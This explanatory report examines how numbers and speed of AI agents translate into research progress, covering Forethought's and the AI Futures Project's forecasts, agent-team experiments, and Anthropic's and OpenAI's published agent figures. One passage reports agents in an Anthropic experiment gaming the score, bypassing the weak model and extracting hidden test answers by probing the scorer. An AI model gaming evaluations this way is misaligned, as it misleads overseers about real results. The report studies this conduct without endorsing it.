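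Forethought doubts that these estimates apply to AI research. They come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by perhaps a factor of two, but forecasts of an intelligence explosion apply them to changes of many orders of magnitude. They measure the effect of more workers, but AI workers would also become faster and more capable. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher were as good as the company's best. Economists also tend to find that labour replaces capital more easily over longer periods, perhaps because companies reorganise production around whatever is plentiful. Fast AI researchers might reorganise their work in days or weeks.

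Better algorithms let researchers run more experiments on the same chips. The most important objection is that the experiments that matter are near-frontier ones, close in size to the largest training runs, and that the number of these is a fixed input. Forethought replies that researchers may be able to learn enough from much smaller experiments. It also points out that the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen over the past ten years, because the largest training runs grew faster than the supply of chips. If such experiments were the bottleneck, progress in algorithms should have slowed.

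Forethought's other main reason is weaker. It considers a ceiling below tenfold implausible and one below 30-fold somewhat implausible, so it concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. It bases these judgements on conversations with AI researchers and on thinking through what very abundant labour could do, such as designing better experiments and improving every part of the software. Someone who finds a tenfold ceiling believable has no reason to reject the economic estimates on this ground.

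Forethought concludes that limited computing power probably would not block an explosion in its early stages but might do so later. It defines an explosion as at least a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute within a year on the same hardware, and gives a 10% to 40% chance of one despite the limit. The limit may affect the early stages more than this suggests. With 1,000 times the labour, the formula gives a 32-fold speed-up at a ρ of 0 and a tenfold one at −0.2, a difference that would matter to a government deciding how much time it has.

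The result also depends heavily on α, which Forethought treats as less important. With ρ at −0.2, the ceiling is about 410 if α is 0.3 and about 6 if α is 0.7. Nobody has measured α for AI research.

Greenblatt guessed, based on informal answers from AI researchers, that they would work about 2.5 times more slowly with a tenth of the computing power. This gives computing power an exponent of 0.4 and leaves 0.6 for labour. Making the staff 1,000 times faster on the same chips would then speed up progress 63 times. With 1,000 times as many people at normal speed instead, the penalty exponent of 0.7 would also apply, and progress would speed up about 18 times.

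The two limits are easy to count twice because they can produce the same result. In Forethought's formula with ρ at 0, 1,000 times the labour gives a 32-fold speed-up, the same as with a penalty exponent of 0.5. An analyst who saw a 32-fold gain from 1,000 copies could not tell whether the copies had got in each other's way or had run short of chips.

### What happens when researchers add agents

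The simplest way to use more copies is to give them all the same task, keep them apart and take the best result. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, tested this with about 100 agents on each of 12 tasks, including writing fast programs for AI chips, formalising a mathematical proof and finding an exploit in a web browser. Each agent worked for 12 hours with a scoring program that could check every attempt. The best result from 20 agents achieved 60% to 94% of the gain from 100 agents, and the best from 50 achieved 81% to 100%.

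Repeated attempts at the same task bring diminishing returns. If scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the best of N independent attempts averages roughly μ + σ × √(2 ln N), so going from 100 to 1,000 agents raises the best score by only about 0.7 standard deviations. Extra attempts help most when each one is unlikely to succeed. With a 1% chance per attempt, 100 attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success, but with a 50% chance per attempt, ten attempts are enough to reach 99.9%.

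Agents do better when they share what they find. In Wang and colleagues' tests, teams of ten agents could post notes on a shared forum. The best of ten such teams beat the best of 100 separate agents on 10 of the 12 tasks. The average advantage was 27%. On the proof task, the best team scored 54.8 out of 100, compared with 19.0 for the best separate agent.

Scores did not keep rising with team size. On the four tasks where the researchers tried single teams of up to 100, the team of 100 always scored lower than the team of 64, and ten teams of ten beat the team of 100 by 8% to 30%. Members of the largest team may have settled on one approach too early. The researchers cite earlier work showing that large groups of people and of language models tend to do this.

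*AIRA_2* (2026) tested different numbers of agents on 30 data science competitions, giving each agent its own graphics chip (GPU). The table shows the average percentage of human competitors that the system beat.

| Agents | After 3 hours | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| 4 | 56.9 | 71.2 | 76.5 |
| 8 | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| 8, not sharing results | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |

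Going from one agent to four helped a great deal, but going from four to eight added almost nothing after the first few hours. Eight agents that did not share results did about as well as a single agent by the end. These figures can't be converted into an exponent, because part of the gain comes from the extra chips and scores near the top of a ranking are harder to raise.

*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* found a similar turning point in software development. The 2026 study is named after Fred Brooks's book *The Mythical Man-Month*, which argued that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Agents building web applications used the fewest tokens each in teams of about eight. In larger teams, the added coordination outweighed the savings. Tokens per agent measure cost, though, and show little about how quickly or how well the team finished.

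How a team divides its work can matter as much as its size. In *AReaL-RSI* (2026), agents that shared results and had specialised roles produced programs for AI chips that ran in 1.9% to 27.5% less time than those from agents working separately. They also beat agents that shared results without specialised roles.

Some tasks can't be divided among agents. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of team across six sets of tasks, in 260 configurations. Teams and single agents had equal total budgets, so each team member could take fewer steps. On financial analysis, the best kind of team scored 80.8% higher than a single agent, because its members could look into different sources at the same time. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, every kind of team scored 39% to 70% lower than a single agent.

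One Minecraft task was to make a stone wall. A single agent looked up the recipe, placed the blocks and crafted the wall in three turns. A team with a coordinator assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although looking up the recipe was instant and every agent could already see the inventory. Only the third agent did anything necessary. Across the tests, coordination added between 58% and 515% in overhead compared with a single agent, depending on how the teams were organised.

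Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to do worse than a single agent on tasks where the single agent already succeeded more than 45% of the time. If this holds generally, extra copies will become less valuable on any given task as models improve, and a penalty exponent measured now may soon be out of date. Their statistical model explains only about 37% of the variation in performance, so it is more useful for choosing a type of team for a task than for predicting how much the team will gain.

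### Are two agents better than one working twice as long?

Most of these experiments do not compare copies with speed directly, but some come close. An agent that works for 12 hours does as much as one that works at double speed for six, if the faster agent's tools also run at double speed. On one task, sorting the nodes of a network into categories, Wang and colleagues found that doubling an agent's time from six to 12 hours raised its average score only from 52.0 to 52.7. Using two agents for six hours instead raised it by 5.4 points.

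The *AIRA_2* figures support the same conclusion. One agent working for 24 hours scored 56.8, while eight agents working for three hours scored 59.9. The gap is within the margin of error, but there is no sign that the single agent had an advantage.

This seems to contradict the principle that a faster researcher can do anything several copies can. The explanation is probably that current agents get worse as they work. In *ResearchGym* (2026), agents working on real AI research problems typically stopped improving after about nine hours and spent the remaining time on retries, debugging and repeated experiments. The researchers linked this to agents losing track of their work as their context filled up.

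A faster agent could avoid the problem by starting afresh from time to time, like several copies working in turn. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) supports this. On one task, a team whose agents periodically discarded their old sessions finished 15% ahead of parallel agents that kept theirs. Communication alone did not prevent agents from stalling. In the same study, running four agents in parallel raised the average best score by 21% on one task but brought no gain on a task of improving the training of a small language model. The language-model task is close to the test Trammell proposed.

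In *AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026), a nine-agent team did better than a single agent on a similar training problem when both were allowed the same number of experiments. The team needed 34 experiments to reach a result that took the single agent 65. In another test, both started from a version that the team had already improved. The team found seven further improvements in 93 experiments, and the single agent found none in 100. The single agent never proposed the first of these improvements.

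This is evidence that several agents choose experiments better than one, which is valuable when chips are scarce. It does not show that nine agents cost less to run, because the researchers matched the two setups on experiments but not on tokens, and the nine-agent team used more tokens.

Gao and colleagues also found that each experiment ran 1.52 times as fast on average with two GPUs as with one, and 2.18 times as fast with four. The agents' thinking time per experiment did not shrink. By Amdahl's law, these figures fit a process in which adding GPUs can shorten about 70% of the time, so even unlimited hardware would make it only about 3.3 times as fast. In this case, faster agents would help more than adding more GPUs.

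Adding agents works best when each one has its own equipment. *ENPIRE* (2026) gave each agent a physical robot and let the agents copy successful methods from one another. Adding more agent-robot pairs sharply cut the time needed to find a reliable way of training a robot. Much of that gain must come from having more robots to run tests, and a company adding agents to a fixed stock of chips would not get that part of it.

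### Nine agents against two people

The best-known comparison between a team of agents and human researchers comes from Anthropic. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 work on how to train a strong model using only the supervision of a weaker one. This AI safety problem stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

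They scored each method by how much of the gap it closed between the weak model's performance and the best the strong model could achieve when trained on correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and closed 23% of the gap. The agents started with those methods, each in its own workspace, and shared their findings and code. They closed 97% of the gap in five days, working 800 hours in total at a cost of about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

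Without different starting points, the agents quickly converged on a few similar ideas, such as having the strong model learn from its own answers. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that in this case they closed almost three times as much of the gap as the two people had, but still under 70% of it. Giving each agent a vague suggestion of where to begin was enough to prevent this convergence. The number of agents was the same in both cases, so the difference in results directly measures how much duplicated work can reduce progress.

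The result is strong evidence that agents can outperform people on this kind of problem, but it may not generalise to others. Anthropic chose a problem with a single objective score, which most problems in the field do not have. The agents' best method closed 94% of the gap on mathematics problems it had not been developed for, but only 47% on coding problems, and their second-best method made the coding results worse. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the methods on a full-size model, Claude Sonnet 4, they found no significant improvement.

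The agents also tried to game the score. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct and told the strong model to choose it, without using the weak model. Others worked out hidden test answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching how the score moved. The researchers detected and disqualified such entries, but they had predicted none of these tricks. Checking for them takes human time, and adding agents does not reduce it.

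We can't tell from the experiment how much the second or ninth agent contributed, because nobody ran one agent for 800 hours or 90 agents for nine hours. Wen and colleagues suggest that thousands of agents could in principle compress months of human research into hours. But a single training run in their experiment took up to two hours, even with very small models. Only about four two-hour runs fit in sequence into an eight-hour day, even with thousands of agents.

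## How do AI 2027 and later models turn copies and speed into research progress?

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the AI 2027 scenario in April 2025. The scenario follows an AI workforce from chips to copies to research progress, so it shows how much the number of copies matters. In March 2027 of the scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of a model called Agent-3, and the company's progress on algorithms becomes four times faster.

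### From 200,000 copies to a fourfold speed-up

AI 2027 first equates 200,000 AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a human, with 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times their normal speed. Four copies therefore do the work of one sped-up coder. In the formula from the first section, this is a task quality of 0.25, which gives 200,000 × 30 × 0.25 = 1.5 million people, all as good as the best coder.

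A footnote to AI 2027 gives a different ratio, the equivalent of roughly eight Agent-3 copies per coder, which would make 25,000 coders instead of 50,000. AI 2027 does not reconcile the two ratios or offer a measurement for either.

AI 2027 then converts coders into research progress using an "AI R&D progress multiplier". A multiplier of 4 means that one week of work on algorithms with AI achieves what would take four weeks without it. The multiplier leaves out growth in computing power, which AI 2027 credits with about half of past AI progress. If algorithms improve four times as fast and computing power grows at its usual rate, overall progress is about 2.5 times as fast, which AI 2027 rounds to "roughly 2x".

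Fifty thousand fast coders achieve so little because coding is only part of research. OpenBrain keeps its human staff because Agent-3 is weak at *research taste*, the ability to decide what to study, which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. AI 2027 predicts that taste will be harder to train than coding because feedback takes longer and there is less data.

| Date in the scenario | Model | Copies | Speed of algorithmic progress |
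|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | not given | 1.5 times |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | not given | 3 times |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 200,000 | 4 times |
| June 2027 | Agent-3 | 250,000 | 10 times |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 300,000 | 50 times |

In AI 2027, the number of copies grows by a quarter from March to June, while the research progress multiplier grows 2.5-fold. From June to September, the number of copies grows by a fifth and the multiplier grows fivefold. Most of the gain comes from better models. A single copy of Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human, even when it runs at human speed. The copies think about 50 times faster than people, so they do about a year of thinking every week, but a shortage of chips for experiments limits the company's research to a 50-fold speed-up.

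The multiplier is hard to measure because it compares a company with an imaginary version of itself without AI. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, specifies that this version has as many staff and chips as OpenBrain would have if past growth continued. Otherwise a company could raise its multiplier by dismissing people whose work AI had taken over, because the remaining staff would achieve less without AI.

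The multiplier also measures relative speed, which can be high for only a short time. For example, if the cost of training a model halves every year with human research, a multiplier of 100 would halve it every 3.65 days. But this might happen only five to ten times before the research reached limits that human researchers would have reached years later.

### What counts as a superhuman coder

Agent-3 is the scenario's first *superhuman coder*. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, define this milestone by several conditions:

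- The agents must fit within 5% of the company's computing budget. Kokotajlo and Lifland chose this figure because they expect leading companies to spend about that share on automated research by then.
- The company must be able to run the agents, but it does not have to do so.
- There must be 30 times as many agents as the company has human research engineers. One agent may consist of several model copies, for example when it makes many attempts at once and keeps the best.
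- The agents must do the coding involved in AI research, such as implementing an experiment. Choosing which experiment to run is not part of the test.
- On average, each agent must finish these tasks in a thirtieth of the time. It does not have to write or think 30 times faster.
- The comparison is with the company's best engineer, and the agents must be able to handle tasks from any researcher's area of expertise.

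Suppose a company has 1,000 research engineers and a million chips. It reaches the milestone if 50,000 of those chips could run 30,000 agents, each finishing in 16 minutes a job that takes the company's best engineer eight hours. An agent that writes 100 times faster than that engineer would still fall short if it needed so many attempts that the job took an hour. A company that had reached the milestone might be running only 2,000 agents that day, with the rest of its chips busy training a model. A count of running agents therefore cannot show whether a company has reached the milestone, which requires timed tests on realistic tasks and an estimate of how many chips the agents need.

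For the comparison with human staff, Kokotajlo and Lifland count "human researchers" instead of research engineers, and the first group is probably larger. They fix this number at their 2025 projection without automation, so a company does not reach the milestone sooner by hiring more slowly or laying people off. When timing tasks, they leave out the wait for experiments to run.

AI 2027 projects that 50,000 coders would be about 30 times OpenBrain's research staff in 2027, which implies a staff of about 1,700. Agent-3 therefore only just meets the definition. If it took eight copies to match one coder instead of four, OpenBrain would have 15 times as many coders as researchers, and Agent-3 would not meet the definition.

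### How coding 100 times faster becomes research five times faster

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that a superhuman coder would make algorithmic progress about five times faster, slightly more than the fourfold speed-up in the scenario. They assume that coding becomes about 100 times faster. By Amdahl's law, that alone would give a fivefold speed-up only if coding took up about 81% of the research process. Rather than assume this, they consider how a company would reorganise its research if code took almost no time or effort to write.

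| Change | Effect on the pace of research |
|---|---|
| Giving the most important project all the chips for a time | 1.5 to 3 times |
| Running smaller experiments where possible | 1.2 to 2 times |
| Wasting less computing on bugs and failed runs | 1.2 to 2 times |
| Testing more in each experiment | 1.1 to 1.5 times |
| Copies sharing the same blind spots | 0.8 to 1 times |

The largest effect comes from how companies divide their chips. If a company today gave its best team all the chips instead of a fifth, the team might work only 1.5 times faster, because the chips would sit idle while people wrote code. With superhuman coders, the team could start each experiment soon after the last one finished, so five times the chips could make it nearly five times as fast.

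Multiplying the effects gives 5.8, with a 90% interval from 3.4 to 10, and the forecasters settle on 5, which they call a guess. The result would be 1.9 if every effect were at the bottom of its range and 18 if every effect were at the top.

This method may give figures that are too high. In a survey the forecasters cite, five current or former employees of leading AI companies estimated how much a large AI workforce would speed up progress. Their direct answers averaged a factor of about 5, but when they estimated each effect separately, such as better debugging or smaller experiments, the product averaged 14. People may count the same saving under more than one heading, and the fivefold estimate could contain the same error.

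### The later milestones

The forecast has three milestones after the superhuman coder. For each step, the forecasters estimate how long human researchers would need without AI help or extra training compute, then divide that time by the multiplier.

| Milestone | Date in the scenario | Human-only time to the next milestone | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | 4 years, with a 15% chance of no gap | 5 |
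| Superhuman AI researcher, able to do the whole job of the best human researcher | August 2027 | 19 years | 25 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher, vastly better than the best human researcher | November 2027 | 95 years | 250 |
| Artificial superintelligence, vastly better than the best human at every cognitive task | December 2027 | – | 2,000 |

The superhuman researcher must also meet the conditions of about 30 times the speed and 30 times the number. The scenario's text gives an example with a slightly shorter human-only time of 3.5 years for the first step. The multiplier rises from 5 to 25 during this step, which has the same effect as a constant multiplier of about 10, so the 3.5 years shrink to about four months.

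The human-only times are very uncertain. The 80% interval for the last step runs from 2.4 years to a million years, and the forecasters think the upper end is too high.

They reached the multiplier of 25 for a superhuman researcher by building up from today's staff:

1. Every researcher works 30 times faster on the same chips, which leaves a thirtieth of the computing for each hour of thought. From informal polls, the forecasters make the same guess as Greenblatt, that a tenth of the computing would leave 40% of the pace, and extend this to 22% for a thirtieth. Thirty times 22% is about 7.
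2. There are 30 times as many researchers, which they estimate is worth another factor of 3.
3. Every researcher is as good as the company's best, worth a factor of 2.5. This is the square root of 6.25, the median answer when eight friends from OpenAI and Google DeepMind compared a staff of the best researchers with a staff of median ones. The forecasters take the square root because a real staff already includes some of the best.
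4. The copies are less varied than human staff, which roughly halves the result.

The total is 26, with a 90% interval from 8 to 139. The first step has a small error, where the formula gives 26% instead of 22% and a factor of about 8 instead of 7.

In this calculation, extra speed helps much more than extra copies. Running 30 times faster gives a sevenfold gain, while running 30 times as many copies gives a threefold gain. If each gain follows a power law, the exponent is about 0.57 for speed and 0.32 for copies. These are lower than the penalty exponents in the previous section partly because they also include the effect of the shortage of chips for experiments.

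A second calculation starts from the survey of five employees. They imagined 30 copies of each colleague, all working 30 times as fast, and estimated that progress would be 1.5 to 20 times today's pace, with an average of about 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland double this average because the question covered overall progress, not just algorithms, then apply the same factor of 2.5 for skill to get 24.

They find it encouraging that the two calculations agree. But both include the factor of 2.5 from the same eight people, and only one includes the loss from less varied researchers. Applying that loss to the second calculation would reduce it to about 12. They also tried multiplying separate effects, as they had for the coder, but rejected the result of 417 as too high.

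The last two multipliers, 250 and 2,000, go beyond anything people have experienced. The same eight researchers guessed that a company whose staff all had the best research taste would progress 3.25 times as fast as one whose staff all had median taste. The forecasters define the superintelligent researcher as two such steps above the best human, which gives a factor of about 10 and a multiplier of 250. They then apply a further factor of 8, which they describe as rough, to reach 2,000.

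### The workforce behind each multiplier

Dean's table lists a workforce and the multiplier for each quarter of 2027. Total output is the number of copies times the speed of each copy.

| Quarter of 2027 | Copies | Tokens a second, each copy | Tokens a second, all copies | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 300,000 | 230 | 69 million | 4 |
| Second | 400,000 | 290 | 116 million | 10 |
| Third | 500,000 | 360 | 180 million | 50 |
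| Fourth | 600,000 | 430 | 258 million | 2,000 |

In the scenario, the research multiplier grows 500-fold over the year, but total token output grows only 3.7-fold. Even if every extra token were as useful as the last, more capable models would have to account for the remaining factor of about 135. Tracking only copies and speeds would therefore miss most of the acceleration in research.

The supplement and the scenario also differ by up to 40% on the number of copies, but by no more than about 16% on their combined output, because the scenario has fewer but faster copies. Dean estimates 300,000 copies in the first quarter, while the scenario has 200,000 in March, running at 30 times human speed. If a person thinks at 10 words a second, as Dean assumes, that speed is about 400 tokens a second per copy, or 80 million in total. For September, Dean estimates that 500,000 copies write 180 million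 tokens a second, while the scenario's 300,000 copies at 50 times human speed write about 200 million.

### Does the scenario bet against Amdahl's law?

Some critics argue that Amdahl's law rules out multipliers as large as 25 or 2,000. If AI cannot speed up a task that takes 10% of researchers' time, such as collecting data from human workers, the overall multiplier cannot exceed 10.

Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that Amdahl's law limits how fast researchers can get through their present tasks, but not how much progress those tasks produce. If implementing experiments takes half of researchers' time and AI cannot speed it up, the law allows at most a twofold speed-up. But if AI also chose experiments that were each worth three times as much, progress could be up to six times as fast. They think a gain of at least 1,000-fold over the best human's choice of experiments is possible. They also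 expect AI-generated data to replace much of what people now supply.

The reply is logically sound, but it makes the forecast depend on research taste, and the main evidence about taste is the survey of eight people and the high pay of top researchers. Differences among humans show that taste matters, but they are weak evidence for how far a machine could surpass the best human.

The objection applies only partly to the superhuman researcher, which by definition can do the whole job of the best researcher 30 times faster, so no important part of the thinking can remain at human speed. The bottleneck instead affects when a company reaches that milestone. A company could have hundreds of thousands of excellent AI coders for years while they remained poor at, say, judging which surprising results were real. In the AI 2027 scenario, the gap between coder and researcher closes in five months,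 but Kokotajlo and Lifland give a 30% chance that it is a scientific problem of this kind, which human researchers would need about 2 to 15 years to solve.

Waiting for experiments limits research progress regardless of the definition. The calculation of the multiplier of 25 accounts for this only through a guess that research would keep 40% of its pace with a tenth of the computing power.

### What the AI Futures Model changed

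The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) replaced the separate forecasts with a single model. Its main milestone, the *automated coder*, doesn't require a fixed number of agents or a fixed speed. A company has an automated coder if it could remove all its human coders, spend 5% of its computing on AI coders instead, and progress as fast as it would with human coders and no AI. This could take 1,000 fast copies or 100,000 slow ones, and is a weaker requirement than 30 times the number at 30 times the speed.

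The model separates coding from research taste. Coding determines how quickly a company can implement its experiments, and taste determines how much it learns from each one. To count as a superhuman AI researcher, an AI now has to match the taste of the best human using 1% of the company's computing power, and also qualify as an automated coder. It no longer has to be 30 times faster and 30 times more numerous.

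In the model, extra coders count for much less than faster ones. Multiplying the number of coders has roughly the same effect as multiplying everyone's speed by the square root of that number (a penalty exponent of about 0.5), so a hundred times as many coders are equivalent to about a tenfold speed-up. For AI 2027's superhuman coder, 30 times as many agents would be equivalent to a speed-up of about 5.5. Combined with 30 times the speed, this gives a factor of about 160, close to the 100-fold speed-up in coding that Kokotajlo and Lifland had assumed.

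The model also includes the limited supply of chips for experiments, so each extra coder adds less as coding improves. The earlier forecast of when the superhuman coder would arrive included only labour.

With typical settings, the new model puts the superhuman coder in December 2031, compared with January 2027 in the version of the old one that it most resembles. The forecasters attribute the five years roughly as follows:

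- about two years to a smaller effect of AI on research before the superhuman coder arrives
- about one year to slower expected growth in computing and staff
- about one year to including the computing needed for experiments
- about one year to other changes in the settings.

The first of these partly corrects an error. Lifland and Jurkovic explain that their code estimated the multiplier wrongly for models between today's and the superhuman coder. If the multiplier was 1.1 at the start and 8.5 at the end, the value halfway should have been 1.87, but the code gave 3.06. Companies are in this intermediate stage now, so the correction matters for estimating how much today's agents speed up research. The old forecast also assumed that doubling research effort would keep software improving twice as fast forever, although ideas get harder to find.

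After coding is automated, progress in the model depends mainly on research taste. The forecasters asked whether better taste alone would make each doubling of the multiplier faster than the last. They estimated how quickly taste improves based on how fast AI has moved through the human range on other skills. With typical settings, each doubling takes 20% longer than the one before, so taste alone does not cause an explosion. In AI 2027's forecast, each doubling took about 30% less time than the one before. The new result is uncertain, since the doublings speed up in 38% of the simulations, and in 17% they do so at least as much as in AI 2027.

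### Forethought's model of automated researchers

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) models the same process with fewer parts. It starts from AI systems that can replace any remote worker in AI research, and argues that soon after such systems exist, companies could run orders of magnitude more of them than there are leading human researchers today.

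When AI researchers double the efficiency of their software, the same chips can run twice as many of them to look for the next improvement. Whether progress speeds up depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of all the research effort so far. If r is 1, each doubling needs twice as much effort as the last but has twice as many researchers working on it, so it takes the same time. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last.

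The AI Futures Project calculates the ratio of each doubling time to the previous one as 2^(1/r − 1). The table applies this formula to ten doublings, a 1,000-fold improvement, assuming the first takes one month.

| r | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 times as long | 25 months |
| 1 | the same | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 6 months |
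| 2 | 0.71 times | 3.3 months |
| 4 | 0.59 times | 2.5 months |

Tom Davidson, who helped develop this approach, had a best guess for r of 2 in 2022 and later reduced it to 1.2. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a median of 4, although the AI Futures Project later reported that the AI 2027 forecast had used 2.77 in one place and 1.56 in another. In the new model's typical case, each doubling takes 20% longer than the one before, which corresponds to an r of slightly less than 0.8. The results differ greatly depending on whether r is above or below 1, and the published estimates fall on both sides.

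Forethought bases its view on how fast software has improved relative to growth in the number of researchers. The computing needed to train a language model to a given level has halved about every eight months, and the cost of running one has halved about every 3.6 months, partly because of cheaper hardware. Forethought settles on a halving time of about six months for both. It concludes that software has probably improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown, which implies an r above 1. This comparison leaves out new abilities, which are harder to measure and may have mattered more than efficiency.

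The two approaches differ on what a government would want to track. In Forethought's model, the number of AI researchers drives progress, so a count of them would be informative if it accounted for their quality. The AI Futures Project criticises related work by Davidson for converting every improvement into extra parallel workers, and considers research taste a more natural unit. If it is right, progress could accelerate while the count stayed flat, because the same number of researchers would be choosing better experiments. Forethought warns of a similar problem for rules based on computing power, because measures of it would quickly go out of date if software improved as fast as Forethought describes on the same chips.

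Neither model settles how much a shortage of chips for experiments would limit an AI workforce. Forethought identifies this shortage and the months needed to train each new model as the two main obstacles, but argues that more efficient algorithms could speed up both experiments and training runs over time. The AI Futures Project includes experiments directly but assumes that they are the bottleneck, and Kokotajlo wants to look more closely at limits on serial speed.

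### Where the authors put reality now

When AI 2027 appeared, its authors' median dates for the superhuman coder ranged from 2028 to 2030, although 2027 was among the most likely single years. The December 2025 model put the typical date for full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model did. A January 2026 correction made the later stages a little slower still.

Kokotajlo's own expectation was closer to the scenario. In the AI Futures Project's post, he wrote that he expected much the same events, perhaps a year or two later, and without any company having as large a lead as OpenBrain, though he mostly deferred to the model over this intuition. He also said he would rather extrapolate AI's effect on coding, measured every six months in careful studies, than the length of tasks AI can complete, but nobody had collected enough data from such studies.

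Later evidence suggests that the delay may be shorter than the model implied. METR estimated in October 2026 that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast as before, mostly because of AI (see the first section). The scenario assumes that algorithms account for half of progress, so an overall speed-up of 1.9 caused entirely by AI would need a multiplier of 2.8. If AI caused only a little more than half of the increase, the multiplier would be about 2. In the scenario's January 2027, Agent-1 gives a multiplier of 2 and Agent-2 gives 3.

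This comparison is rough because METR measured benchmark scores, not algorithmic progress, and its estimate is uncertain. A multiplier of 2 or 3 also comes from the part of the scenario that AI 2027 treats as best supported, or just after it. That is before the superhuman coder and the much larger gains that depend on research taste.

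## What do the figures that AI companies publish show?

AI companies tend to publish either a number of AI copies or a speed-up, for different months and in different units, whereas AI 2027 gives its fictional company exact figures for both. Between June and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released counts of agents, hours of agent work, shares of code and estimates of their pace of progress.

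### Anthropic's 30,000 agents

Anthropic published its agent count on 17 September 2026, in the first of a set of measurements that it plans to release regularly. Mint reports about 30,000 agents at any one time in August, and Ghaffary's Bloomberg report, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, gives over 30,000. Neither account defines an agent, so it is unclear whether the count includes subagents and waiting sessions. The count excludes any agents outside Anthropic's most-used internal platform.

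Even with a clear definition of an agent, a count of agents would not show how much work they do. Running day and night, 30,000 agents supply 720,000 agent-hours a day. If each agent-hour equals an hour of human work, that makes 90,000 eight-hour days of human work every day. If each equals a tenth of an hour, it makes 9,000. Both rates are only illustrations. At the first rate, Anthropic's agents would do nine times as much work as the roughly 10,000 people whom Epoch AI counted at the leading AI companies in 2025. At the second, they would do slightly less.

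The same release includes a figure that allows a rough check on how busy the agents are. An automatic monitor checks every action before an agent takes it, and it analysed more than 1 billion decisions in August. If 30,000 agents were open throughout the month, that is about 45 decisions per agent-hour, or one every 80 seconds. An agent that took an action every 20 seconds while working would have been working about a quarter of the time. But some of the gaps between actions might be long-running commands rather than idle time. Such commands take up most of the tool time in Zhu and colleagues' coding sessions.

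Some of the agents work on safety rather than on making models more capable. In a sample week in July, about 12% of the computing for AI-driven research went to safety work, compared with 6% of the computing for all AI research. If the agents were divided in the same way, about 3,600 of the 30,000 would have been doing safety research.

### What it means for Claude to "lead"

The same release introduced the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, a prototype measure of how much of the company's AI research Claude performs. The index uses a six-level scale from Epoch AI. At AL0, AI plays no part. At AL3, AI collaborates, doing large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, AI leads and can complete most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL5, AI would find a problem, decide what to do, and develop, test and deploy a solution with nobody involved.

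Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or AL4, the levels at which Claude collaborates or leads, so it was collaborating on roughly 64%. Anthropic's own models made these ratings from Slack messages and other internal records. This makes the measurement easy to repeat, but a newer model may rate the same record differently. Running the old and new raters on the same month's work would show how much of a rise came from the change of rater.

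A share of work also depends on how the analyst weights the tasks. Suppose a team completes four tasks in a 40-hour week, three that take an hour each and one that takes 37 hours. If an agent leads the three short tasks, it leads 75% of the work by number of tasks but only 7.5% by hours.

The rise from 1% to 26% partly reflects where the threshold between AL3 and AL4 is set. If Claude became slightly better at many tasks that it already did under close direction, a large share of them could move from AL3 to AL4 within months. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and research is plausibly close to full automation by the end of that year. The extrapolation assumes that the remaining tasks are no harder to hand over than the first quarter of tasks.

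The index and the agent count measure different things. A company with ten agents could score 26%, and Anthropic could double its agents without changing its score.

### OpenAI's research intern

On 6 September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated research intern. OpenAI means a system that can complete clearly specified research tasks under people's direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

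OpenAI counts hours of agent work instead of agents. In mid-August, its research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, agents ran for fewer total hours than people worked. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* interprets the 3.1 as how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. The ratio is still easier to interpret than Anthropic's count because it is based on a stated workday length and a comparison with a human workforce.

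The two companies' figures are far apart when converted to the same unit. OpenAI's figure of 3.1 workdays means that agents run for about 25 hours per person per day, so on average about one agent is running at any moment for each member of its research organisation. At that ratio, Anthropic would need about 29,000 research staff to have 30,000 agents, several times more than it plausibly employs. Either Anthropic runs many more agents per person than OpenAI, or its count includes agents that OpenAI's measure of running time would exclude.

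OpenAI's spending figures are another reason to distrust conversion rates. Its median researcher, ranked by agent use, used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices customers pay, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that GPT-5 could do an hour of human debugging work for $1 to $10. At that rate, $600 a day would buy 60 to 600 hours of human work, but OpenAI does not claim that its researchers get that much work from agents. Newer models may cost more per task, but the more likely explanation for the gap is that real research uses far more tokens than the short tasks behind the estimate.

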